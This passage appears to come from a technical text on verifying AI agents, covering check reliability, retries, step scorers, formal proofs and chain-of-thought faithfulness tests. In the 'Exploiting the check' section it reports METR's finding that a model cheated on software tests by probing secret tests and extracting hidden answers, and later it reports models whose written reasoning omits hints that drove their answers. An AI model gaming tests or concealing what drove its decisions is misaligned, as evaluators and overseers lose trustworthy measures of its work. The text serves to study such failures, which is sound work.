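P(correct | passed) = p · a ÷ (p · a + (1 − p) · f)

The numerator is the share of all runs that are correct and pass. The denominator adds the faulty runs that also pass.

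Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of faulty ones. The table shows what happens when two agents each complete 2,000 runs.

| | Agent with 60% success | Agent with 5% success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 1,200 | 100 |
| Correct runs that pass | 1,140 | 95 |
| Faulty runs | 800 | 1,900 |
| Faulty runs that pass | 160 | 380 |
| Chance that a passed result is correct | 1,140 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 88% | 95 ÷ 475 = 20% |

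With the same check, a pass is much less reliable for the weaker agent because its faulty runs outnumber its correct ones by 19 to 1. For 88% of its passing runs to be correct, the check's false acceptance rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.7%.

A shop that gives its agent harder cases should therefore expect a pass from the check to be less reliable, even if the check's error rates stay the same. To estimate how much less, the shop needs to measure the agent's success rate on those cases another way, such as by careful human review of a random sample.

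### Retrying until the check passes

It's tempting to let an agent try again whenever the check rejects its result. Let q be the chance that one attempt passes:

q = p · a + (1 − p) · f

If attempts are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance that attempt n is the first to pass is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ · q. The chance that it is the first to pass and is also correct is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ · p · a. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the passing attempt is correct, p · a ÷ q, which is the same as for a single attempt.

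The agent with a 5% success rate would need an average of 4.2 attempts to pass the check. Retrying until a result passes would increase the share of tasks that end with a correct result from 5% to 20%, but the other 80% would end with a faulty result that passed the check.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that giving the agent more computing power does not remove this ceiling. On two sets of programming problems, weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed the tests, so the false acceptance rate varied between models. When they counted the harm of accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

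Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes passes on later attempts less reliable. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on half its tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, with the same check. About 70% of the results that pass on the first attempt are correct. By the fifth attempt, most of the remaining tasks are hard ones, and only about 27% of the results that pass are correct. If the agent retries every task until it passes, 54% of all accepted results are correct.

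*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a related problem in mathematics. As models generated more solutions per problem, accuracy rose under both automatic and human grading, but the gap between the two scores persisted.

Retrying also requires that each attempt can start from the same state. That works for a code change in a test environment, but a second attempt at the kettle refund may pay the customer twice unless the shop reverses the first payment. If the check wrongly rejects a correct refund, an automatic retry can cause the error the check was meant to prevent.

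### Exploiting the check

The calculations so far treat false acceptance as a fixed rate. An agent can raise this rate by looking for ways to pass the check without doing the task.

METR (2026) encountered this in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. That horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time.

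METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same ReAct harness.

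The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The test suite had few tasks long enough to determine which figure is right. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Only five would take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. After METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of the informative long tasks.

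An outcome check would give the same score to a model that solved a task and one that extracted the answer. METR needed the trace to tell these cases apart, because it shows how the model reached its result. The 11.3-hour estimate also depends on METR having found the cheating, because any undetected cases would count as successes.

METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how much the model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

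### One success and repeated success

A correct refund in one run shows that the agent can handle the request, but not how often it will. Zhu and Cai make this distinction between capability and reliability for agents in general. Yao and colleagues measure the two with different scores.

Suppose the shop runs a task n times and c runs succeed. For k runs drawn from those n, the scores for the task are

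pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The first estimates the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second estimates the chance that all of them do. A benchmark averages each score over its tasks.

If the refund agent succeeds in six of eight test runs, pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or about 96%, and pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. Pass@k may matter more to a programmer who can try several solutions and recognise a good one, but the shop needs pass^k because every customer expects a correct refund.

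In Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight runs, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The higher figure means that the failures were concentrated in some tasks, while the model solved others almost every time. The shop can therefore use repeated tests to find which kinds of request to send to a person.

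*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that comparing database states is well suited to repeated testing because the criterion for success is unambiguous. A less reliable check would distort the score. If it independently rejected 5% of correct results, an agent that was always correct would have a measured pass^8 of about 66%.

### Late, disputed and unobservable outcomes

Some results occur only after the agent stops. The payment service may accept the refund but credit the card three days later. A check at the end of the run can confirm only that the service accepted the request, so the shop has to check again when the money is due. A fault in a code change may take months to appear, by which time other developers may have changed the same code.

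Other results exist, but people disagree about whether they are good enough. METR's maintainers rejected many of the human changes, but on average they rated these changes 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about final details. A shop and its customer could likewise agree that $64 reached the card but disagree about whether the refund should have covered delivery, a dispute that better access to the payment records would not settle.

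An agent's own decision can also make a result impossible to observe. Suppose the refund agent refuses some requests because it suspects fraud. The shop may eventually discover that an approved request was fraudulent, but if the agent refuses an honest customer, the records show no payment, just as they would for a dishonest one. The shop could estimate how often the agent refuses honest customers by having a person investigate a random sample of refusals, though the investigator couldn't be certain who was honest either.

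## Checking whether the reasoning is valid

Suppose the refund agent looks up the orders and the policy, gets the supervisor's approval and refunds $64 for order 4417. Before requesting the refund, it writes, "Damaged goods are refundable, so the kettle qualifies." The type, execution and outcome checks all pass, and the customer gets the right refund. But the agent never compared the delivery date with the 30-day limit. If the customer had meant order 4391, which arrived 41 days ago, the same sentence would have supported a refund that the policy forbids.

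### Validity, truth and relevance

The agent's sentence leaves out a premise. The full argument is:

1. Damaged goods are refundable.
2. The kettle is damaged.
3. Therefore, the kettle is refundable.

This argument doesn't show that the kettle qualifies, however you read its first line. If the line means that all damaged goods are refundable, the argument is valid, but the premise is false because the shop's policy has a time limit. If it means that damaged goods can be refundable, the premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the kettle might be too old.

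An argument can also be valid and have true premises but be irrelevant to the decision. The table shows these three properties separately for a refund of order 4417.

| Argument | Are the premises true? | Does the conclusion follow? | Is it relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 30 days and order 4417 arrived 12 days ago, so it is within the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The limit is 30 days and order 4417 arrived 3 days ago, so it is within the limit | No | Yes | Yes |
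| The limit is 30 days and order 4417 arrived 12 days ago, so it needs no approval | Yes | No | Yes |
| The limit is 30 days and order 4391 arrived 41 days ago, so order 4391 is too old | Yes | Yes | No |

A checker can test validity by reading only the argument. It needs the shop's records and policy to test the premises, and the customer's request to test relevance.

Researchers often use "valid" more broadly. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a chain of thought valid when each step is correct under the rules of its field and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. A step that starts from the wrong delivery date would fail this test even if its conclusion followed from that date. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks where possible, such as redoing the arithmetic, and treat a judge's rating as weaker evidence.

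The kettle argument also depends on the agent's unstated assumption that no other condition applies. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record format with a field for such assumptions, which argumentation theorists call warrants. The format also records what kind of claim the agent is making, because different claims need different evidence. In the shop, a claim about a delivery date needs an order record, while a claim about what the shop allows needs the policy. TRACE is a design with no experimental results yet.

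The four main ways to check a written argument differ in what they read and return:

| Method | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained step scorer | The task and the steps so far | A score for each step |
| Recomputation | Steps rewritten as calculations and rules | The step that fails, and why |
| Formal proof | A step translated into a logical statement | A proof, or no proof |
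| Evidence judge | A step, the steps before it and the available documents or tool results | Whether the evidence supports the step |

### Models trained to score steps

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. The most direct training data are human labels that mark steps as right or wrong. These are expensive, so developers often generate labels automatically. They have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer.

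A label of this kind measures whether a step is promising, not whether it is valid. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls such scoring prospective, because it predicts the chance of a correct outcome, and contrasts it with a retrospective check of the step itself. A prospective scorer could rate the kettle sentence highly because a refund for order 4417 is correct.

Step scorers are usually tested on ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of solutions written by language models to problems from four mathematics datasets of increasing difficulty. Each solution is labeled with its first wrong step, or as having none, and the scorer has to predict that label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, predicts that the error is at the first step whose estimated probability of being valid falls below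 0.5.

The benchmark combines two accuracies into one score:

F1 = 2 · a · b ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the scorer finds the exact first error, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A scorer that accepts everything has b = 1 and a = 0, so its F1 is 0. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, F1 is 0.72. The false acceptance rate can be lower than 1 − a, because 1 − a also includes faulty solutions that the scorer rejects while pointing to the wrong step.

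Scorers trained on automatic labels do poorly on this test. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) gives F1 scores, out of 100, for two such training signals:

| Training signal | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the right answer from this step | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
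| Change in that chance caused by this step | 51.8 | 43.8 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 36.6 |

These are comparison methods, not the best scorers available. In the September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on much more step-labeled data, was the strongest overall. The paper's new method improved on a scorer trained with ordinary step labels by 9.2%, but beat the Qwen model only on MATH, by 4.2%.

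A score also doesn't explain what is wrong. The related benchmark MR-Ben requires an explanation and a correction of each error as well as its position. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) tested only the position because its scorers could not produce explanations or corrections. A low score for the kettle sentence would therefore not show the shop that the 30-day limit was missing.

Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to agents. *GPRM* (2026) describes Agent Error Bench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest critical error in an agent's run and, in a harder version, also the part of the agent responsible. The runs come from simulated household tasks, online shopping and general research questions.

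*AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools. Models that judged individual steps more accurately also judged final results more accurately. In choosing the best of several runs, a selector that considered the final result and then the steps consistently did better, but the best selector remained well below the 77.4% a perfect one would have achieved.

The labels for steps after an error depend partly on convention. If the agent misreads the delivery date as 41 days ago and concludes that the kettle is too old, the conclusion follows logically from the date it read, even though that date is wrong. *AgentProcessBench* carries the error forward to later steps in its standard labels, so a low score on a later step doesn't necessarily mean that the step itself is invalid.

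### Recomputing the steps

If a step is a calculation, a program can redo it. Suppose the agent writes that 5 October is 21 days after a kettle's delivery on 23 September. Subtracting the dates gives 12 days, so the step is wrong whatever the agent decides next.

The difficulty is getting from ordinary prose to something a program can run. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, use language models for the translation:

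1. A model reads only the task and lists its facts, assumptions, constraints and starting values.
2. A model reads the argument and rewrites each step in a small formal language, with the premises that the step uses.
3. A program checks that every premise appears before the step that uses it, repeats the calculations and tests the constraints that it can evaluate.
4. A judge assesses the remaining constraints and deductions, and whether the conclusion follows.
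5. If a check fails, the original model receives the step number and the error, and tries to repair its argument.

Zhong and colleagues tested the checker alone on ProcessBench's school mathematics problems. It had a false acceptance rate of 9.7% and a false rejection rate of 11.4%. These rates are not comparable with the step scorers' results in the table above, though they look much better, because here the checker only had to accept or reject a whole solution. School mathematics also suits a method that repeats calculations.

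A program can check much more of the reasoning in some subjects than in others. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the program checked 80.7% of the calculation steps. On questions about family relationships in short stories, it checked 2.8% of the calculation steps and less than 1% of the constraints, leaving the rest to the judge. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program with a judge on the AIME problems, the share of correct final answers fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of only two answers out of 30.

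VeryTrace could still accept the kettle sentence. If the task description includes the policy and the delivery date, the first model lists the 30-day limit and the program finds that 12 is less than 30. The judge that assesses the conclusion is told to assume that all constraints hold. VeryTrace would then confirm that the kettle qualifies without testing whether the agent's own argument used the limit.

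*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning while the model is still writing it. Before deployment, a language model turns a written policy into small verification programs. During the run, a copy of the agent's model periodically reads the reasoning so far and extracts the values that these programs need. Each program returns true, false or unknown. If one returns false, the harness discards the text written since the check began and gives the model the reason for the failure. After five failed corrections, the system outputs "No solution". Tool calls that change something have to wait for the result of the check.

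The project's web page by Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, also titled *interwhen*, gives an example similar to the kettle one. A shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method, the agent chooses a different one, and the verifier sends the agent a message that the refund is not allowed. On simulated telecom support tasks, the system raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-30B completed from 32% to 87%. This increase measures the benefit to the agent, not how often the checks were right.

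The guarantee holds only if the extracted values are correct. If the model extracts 12 days from a passage about order 4391, the program correctly calculates that 12 is less than 30 and allows the wrong refund. Missing values are also a problem, because Bhat and colleagues define a trace as compliant if no rule ever returns false. Under that definition, an agent that never mentions the delivery date has not broken the 30-day rule. The shop should require the rule to return "true" before it executes `issue_refund`.

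### Translating steps into a formal proof

Unlike recomputation, a proof checker can test a general deduction, such as a step from one inequality to another. Lean, the language that Lean4Agent uses to check workflows, accepts a proof only if every inference in it follows from the stated premises.

Liu and colleagues apply Lean to individual steps of a mathematical solution. Their system, Safe, works like this:

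1. A program or a language model splits the solution into steps.
2. GPT-4o translates each step into a Lean statement, with what held before the step as the premises and the step's result as the conclusion.
3. Lean checks that the statement is well formed.
4. A model trained to write proofs searches for one, and Lean checks it.

Each step ends in one of four states: it needed no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the search found no proof. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model to choose among five solutions, and Liu and colleagues report that the combination improved the choice.

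With a limited number of attempts, the proof-writing model proved more than 80% of the translated steps. This figure measures how often the search found a proof, not how accurately the check judges steps. A step left unproved may still be correct, because the search may have stopped too early or the translation may have turned the step into a false statement. Lean can express algebra and number theory well, but Liu and colleagues note that geometry and combinatorics may be harder to express in it.

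A bad translation can also have the opposite effect and make a faulty step provable. Here is one translation of the kettle sentence:

```lean
theorem kettle_qualifies
    (Item : Type) (kettle : Item)
    (Damaged Refundable : Item → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ x, Damaged x → Refundable x)
    (damaged : Damaged kettle) :
    Refundable kettle :=
  rule kettle damaged
```

The line beginning with `rule` states that every damaged item is refundable, and the next line states that the kettle is damaged. The proof, on the last line, applies the rule to the kettle. Lean correctly accepts it, but the rule is not the shop's policy. The same proof would work for order 4391, because the statement doesn't include the delivery date.

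A better translation would give the rule a second condition:

`∀ x, Damaged x → days x ≤ 30 → Refundable x`

Lean would now reject the proof, because the argument doesn't establish that the kettle arrived within 30 days. Adding the premise that it arrived 12 days ago would make the conclusion provable. Lean cannot show which of the two translations is correct, because it doesn't check them against the policy. As with translations of policies into rules, correct syntax is not evidence that a translation has the right meaning.

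Zhong and colleagues warn that a translator model that sees the argument might leave out a constraint that the argument violates, so that the translated constraints agree with the argument. VeryTrace therefore lists the task's constraints before it reads the argument. Compared with a single translation step, this separation raised success from 88.4% to 94.7% on 150 robot planning tasks, but lowered it from 70.7% to 69.3% on 150 questions about family relationships.

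Even with this separation, the translator can add the agent's false premise to the list of assumptions. Under VeryTrace's instructions, it should add any assumption that the argument states, which could include "damaged goods are refundable". A judge would then have to notice that this conflicts with the 30-day limit.

Bhat and colleagues reduce how much text a person has to review. In the Lean version of their system, a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, the verification programs, and proofs that each program matches its rule in the specification. A person then needs to check only the specification against the original policy. If the specification omits the 30-day limit and the reviewer misses this, the programs will omit it too and the proofs will still hold.

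### Asking whether the evidence supports a step

A judge can compare "damaged goods are refundable" with the policy that `get_policy` returned, without translating either into code. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVER, a system that makes this kind of comparison before an agent acts. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean that the evidence supports the written reasoning, not that the reasoning reflects what produced the action.

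For each step, SAVER considers the task, the earlier steps, and any retrieved documents or tool results. In the formal description, a step gets a support score between 0 and 1, and fails if the score is below 0.5. The share of failed steps is then

U = failed steps ÷ all steps

If the refund agent writes three steps and only the claim about damaged goods fails, U is 1/3.

A language model acts as the auditor. It identifies the faulty step, classifies the fault as one of six types, such as a missing assumption, circular reasoning or overgeneralisation, and states what would fix it. The kettle sentence would probably count as an overgeneralisation. SAVER edits only the faulty part and audits the argument again, for up to ten rounds.

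In one example, an agent had to find the seating capacity of an arena. It guessed 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000 that no document supported. The auditor flagged the guess, and the repaired argument used a capacity taken from a source.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, arguments averaged 1.98 faults with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 0.37 with SAVER. The same auditing procedure guided the repairs and counted the remaining faults, so some of the improvement may come from learning to pass the audit. Yuan and colleagues do not compare the audit's verdicts with human labels, so its false acceptance and false rejection rates are unknown.

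Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) compared their judge's verdicts with known answers in *VerifiAgent*. The judge first looks for gaps and contradictions in a solution. It then solves the problem itself with a suitable tool, such as a Python interpreter, a logic solver or a search engine, and compares the results. The table shows the share of solutions it judged correctly, alongside the share for a plain judge using the same model, GPT-4o.

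| Type of problem | Dataset | Plain judge | Judge with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GSM8K | 93% | 96% |
| Harder mathematics | MATH | 75% | 85% |
| Logic | FOLIO | 75% | 76% |
| Logic | ProverQA | 75% | 77% |
| Questions across several documents | HotpotQA | 56% | 61% |

GPT-4o is an old model, so current judges may do much better, but it is still informative that tools helped most on the harder mathematics problems and barely at all on logic. The method also compares final results, so a faulty argument that reaches the right answer can pass. The kettle sentence might pass this way, because a judge that worked out the case independently would also conclude that order 4417 qualifies.

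### Correct answers with faulty steps

Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that reached a correct answer through a circular argument. The agent named the book series *Animorphs* only because a phrase in the question reminded it of a book in that series. It then used this guess to derive a conclusion that the guess already assumed.

They do not report how often this happens, but their results imply a minimum. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave the correct answer to 38.3% of the questions, while only 24.9% of its arguments had no fault that the auditor could find. Even if every faultless argument led to a correct answer, the remaining 13.4 percentage points of correct answers must have come with at least one flagged step. That is 35% of all its correct answers. The same calculation works for two similar datasets:

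| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMHQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 38.3% | 44.2% | 27.1% |
| Arguments with no flagged step | 24.9% | 17.4% | 13.3% |
| Minimum share of correct answers with a flagged step | 35% | 61% | 51% |

These minimums assume that both measurements cover the same questions and that the auditor's flags are right. If the auditor often flags sound steps, the true shares could be lower. The results also come from one small model and should not be applied to current agents.

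Repairing the arguments hardly changed how often the answers were correct. On HotpotQA, the full system raised the share of arguments with no flagged step from 33.7% without repair to 81.4%, while the share of correct answers went from 44.0% to 43.7%. Either many of the flagged faults did not affect the answer, or many were false alarms. Either way, a team that checked only the agent's answers would have missed the change in its arguments.

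### A poker agent that breaks its own rule

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured separately whether an agent's decision followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched its decision. The study is a single-author preprint that covers one game, Texas Hold'em poker. Poker is useful here because a program can calculate the numbers a decision depends on.

The first of these is equity, the player's chance of winning the hand. The second is the pot odds, which give the price of staying in:

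pot odds = amount to call ÷ (pot + amount to call)

A player who must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10 ÷ 60, or 0.167. Calling gains chips on average if the player's equity is higher than that.

In the main experiments, each of three models played 200 hands under four different prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning and a labelled line with the decision. In a separate diagnostic run with two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, the prompt told the agent to write four labelled lines before its action: its estimate of its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The prompt also supplied the rule:

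- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise, call.

A program could then test whether the decision followed from the agent's own numbers and whether the action matched the decision. It tested the equity estimate by simulating 500 random outcomes of each hand.

Actions almost always matched decisions. The two differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although only 62% of DeepSeek's responses included the decision line.

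Wang had also tried to find the decision by searching the agent's prose for phrases such as "should raise". This parser could read only 51% of the responses, and it flagged Haiku's actions as contradicting its decisions 26.4% of the time. Most of this apparent inconsistency came from the parser. Agents often mention several possible actions before choosing one, and the parser took the last phrase it recognised, which was frequently an action the agent had rejected.

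The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In the diagnostic run, Haiku made 2,032 decisions over 150 hands, and 1,928 of its responses were complete enough to analyse. In 62.1% of these, its action matched a reference action calculated from the simulated equity. Of the 731 that did not match, 653 had four readable lines, and Wang sorted these errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of the 653 errors |
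|---|---|
| The equity estimate was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% |
| The inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow | 33.4% |
| The case was close to a threshold | 28.8% |

In one of the 218 cases in the middle row, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. Since 0.42 is well above 0.217, the rule required a raise, but Haiku decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents". It then called, so its action matched its decision, and the only error was in the inference that led to that decision.

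Calling might even have been a good move. Wang describes the reference rule as a simplification, and a player with a weak hand against several opponents may have good reason to be careful. But Haiku's argument contained no exception for such hands, just as the refund agent's argument contained no time limit. In both cases, the agent took a sensible action that its argument did not support.

In 99.5% of its misapplications, Haiku acted more cautiously than its rule required, whereas trouble with the arithmetic should have produced errors in both directions. When Wang told the agent in a follow-up to apply the rule mechanically and not to comment on the quality of the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. The problem was also much rarer in DeepSeek-Reasoner, where it made up 8.4% of the errors that Wang could interpret.

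Wang argues that these results do not depend on the reference action, because the test compares the agent's decision with its own rule. That is true of each verdict, but the 33.4% does depend on the reference because it covers only decisions that differed from it. The study therefore cannot show how often Haiku chose the right action despite breaking its own rule. The labelled lines may also have changed how the agents played, and matching lines do not prove that the written reasoning produced the action.

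The shop could use the same format for refunds. Before calling `issue_refund`, the agent would have to fill in the order number, the days since delivery, the time limit and its decision. A program could compare the first three with the shop's records and policy, then test whether the decision follows. The agent could no longer justify a refund just by writing that damaged goods are refundable, because the line for days since delivery would be empty. But the form covers only the conditions its designer included. If the shop later excluded clearance items from refunds and nobody added a line for this, an agent could fill in every line correctly and still approve a refund that the policy forbids.

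## Checking whether the written reasoning produced the action

Suppose the refund agent writes, "Order 4417 arrived 12 days ago, and 12 days is within the 30-day limit", then requests the refund. The premises are true and relevant, and the conclusion follows. But if the agent requests a refund for every customer who reports damage, and would have requested this one at 41 days too, the argument is valid but unfaithful, because the time limit played no part in the decision.

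A proof checker or a judge given the shop's policy would accept this argument, since neither tests what the agent would have done otherwise. Wang's poker study compared an agent's decisions with its written rule but could not show that the rule produced them. Faithfulness tests therefore change something, such as the input or the written reasoning, and check whether the action changes too.

### Changing the stated reason

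*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes whatever the chain of thought gave as the deciding factor. For the kettle, it would work like this:

1. Record the agent's argument and its decision to refund order 4417.
2. In a test copy of the shop's records, change the delivery date from 12 days ago to 41 days ago and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the agent again, with the harness intercepting any refund request instead of executing it.
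4. Compare the new decision with the one that the written argument implies, which is now a refusal.

If the agent still requests the refund, the delivery date did not determine its decision. One pair of runs is weak evidence because the model samples its output, so the shop should repeat both versions. If the agent requests the refund in 97 of 100 runs at 12 days and 95 of 100 at 41 days, the limit has almost no effect on its decision.

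A refusal at 41 days shows that the delivery date affects the decision, but the agent may still be using a different rule from the one it wrote. An agent that refuses everything older than 14 days would behave correctly at both 12 and 41 days. A third version, with delivery 20 days ago, would reveal the mismatch because that agent would wrongly refuse it.

The test covers only the reasons the agent wrote down. If something else influenced the decision, changing the delivery date won't reveal what it was.

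### Adding a hint

A hint test plants an influence and then looks for it in the text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the test counts the hint as having influenced it. All other cases drop out.
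4. A judge reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The shop could do the same by adding a note to the order record saying that a colleague has already promised the refund. If the agent refuses the refund without the note but pays it with the note, its written reasoning should mention the note.

Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts could lower accuracy by as much as 36%, and that the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in the prompt about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Anthropic also found that the unfaithful explanations were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity did not explain the omissions.

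Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The five kinds of hint that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

These figures come from using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Young also used a second method, searching first for telltale phrases and then sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three judges. The table shows the share of cases in which each method found an acknowledgment.

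| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

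The professor hint has the second-lowest rate under one method and the highest under the other. Claude judged whether the argument depended on the hint, while the phrase search accepted any mention of the professor. A text that mentions the professor but presents its answer as independently reached could therefore pass the phrase search and fail Claude's check.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was broader and the model may have changed, so the increase doesn't show that the model became more faithful. Some answers may also have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run.

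### Thinking text and the visible answer

Many models write their reasoning in a separate thinking text before the answer that the user reads. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched both the thinking text and the answer for words connected with the hint. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
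|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The share of cases in which only the thinking text mentioned it ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A shop that keeps the agent's message to the customer but deletes its thinking text would lose most of this evidence, as would the log that Bindschaedler and colleagues designed, which leaves out the chain of thought.

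The keyword search was crude because it would miss a paraphrase and its keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can appear in a text that never refers to the hint. Leaving the hint out of the answer is also not necessarily concealment, since a reply to a multiple-choice question is usually short.

### Omissions and false reports

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse failing to mention an influence with giving a false reason. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any readable account of it must leave things out. The refund agent could truthfully cite the time limit and omit the colleague's promise, even if both affected its decision.

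The experiments covered three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant texts as unfaithful, but other tests gave different results for many of them. One test replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B with the professor hint, the answer changed for roughly 20% to 40% of the texts that had failed the hint test. Another test altered the model's parameters to remove the information in one reasoning step. For the same model, at least half of the texts that this method could examine contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

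Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint, using the pass@k calculation with a mention counted as a success. For the professor hint, the chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern. Some omissions therefore seem to be due to chance, while others seem systematic. But the shop reads only the text that preceded the refund, so a mention in one of 15 other texts would not have warned it.

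An unmentioned hint can also affect the action through the written reasoning. The colleague's promise might lead the agent to describe the damage as more serious, and that description might then lead to the refund. Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. They found that part of the hint's effect could pass through a chain of thought that never mentioned it. Such reasoning is incomplete, but it helps produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterward.

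### Deleting and reordering steps

Another group of tests changes the reasoning but keeps the question the same. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured how much models' answers depended on their chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, within one model family, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its chain of thought more than both smaller and larger models did. A larger model may be able to answer an easy question without writing out any reasoning, so low dependence can be a sign of ability.

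Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested individual sentences in the reasoning of 16 models, on up to six tasks. They deleted one sentence at a time, presented each sentence alone, and shuffled the order. The first two tests give the measures

- necessity = deletions that change the answer ÷ all deletions
- sufficiency = sentences that recover the answer alone ÷ all sentences

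and a combined score of necessity × (1 − sufficiency). If the refund agent writes three sentences, one deletion changes its decision and one sentence alone recovers it, the score is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22.

The table shows necessity on two tasks, deciding whether a film review is positive and solving school mathematics problems.

| Model | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
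| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
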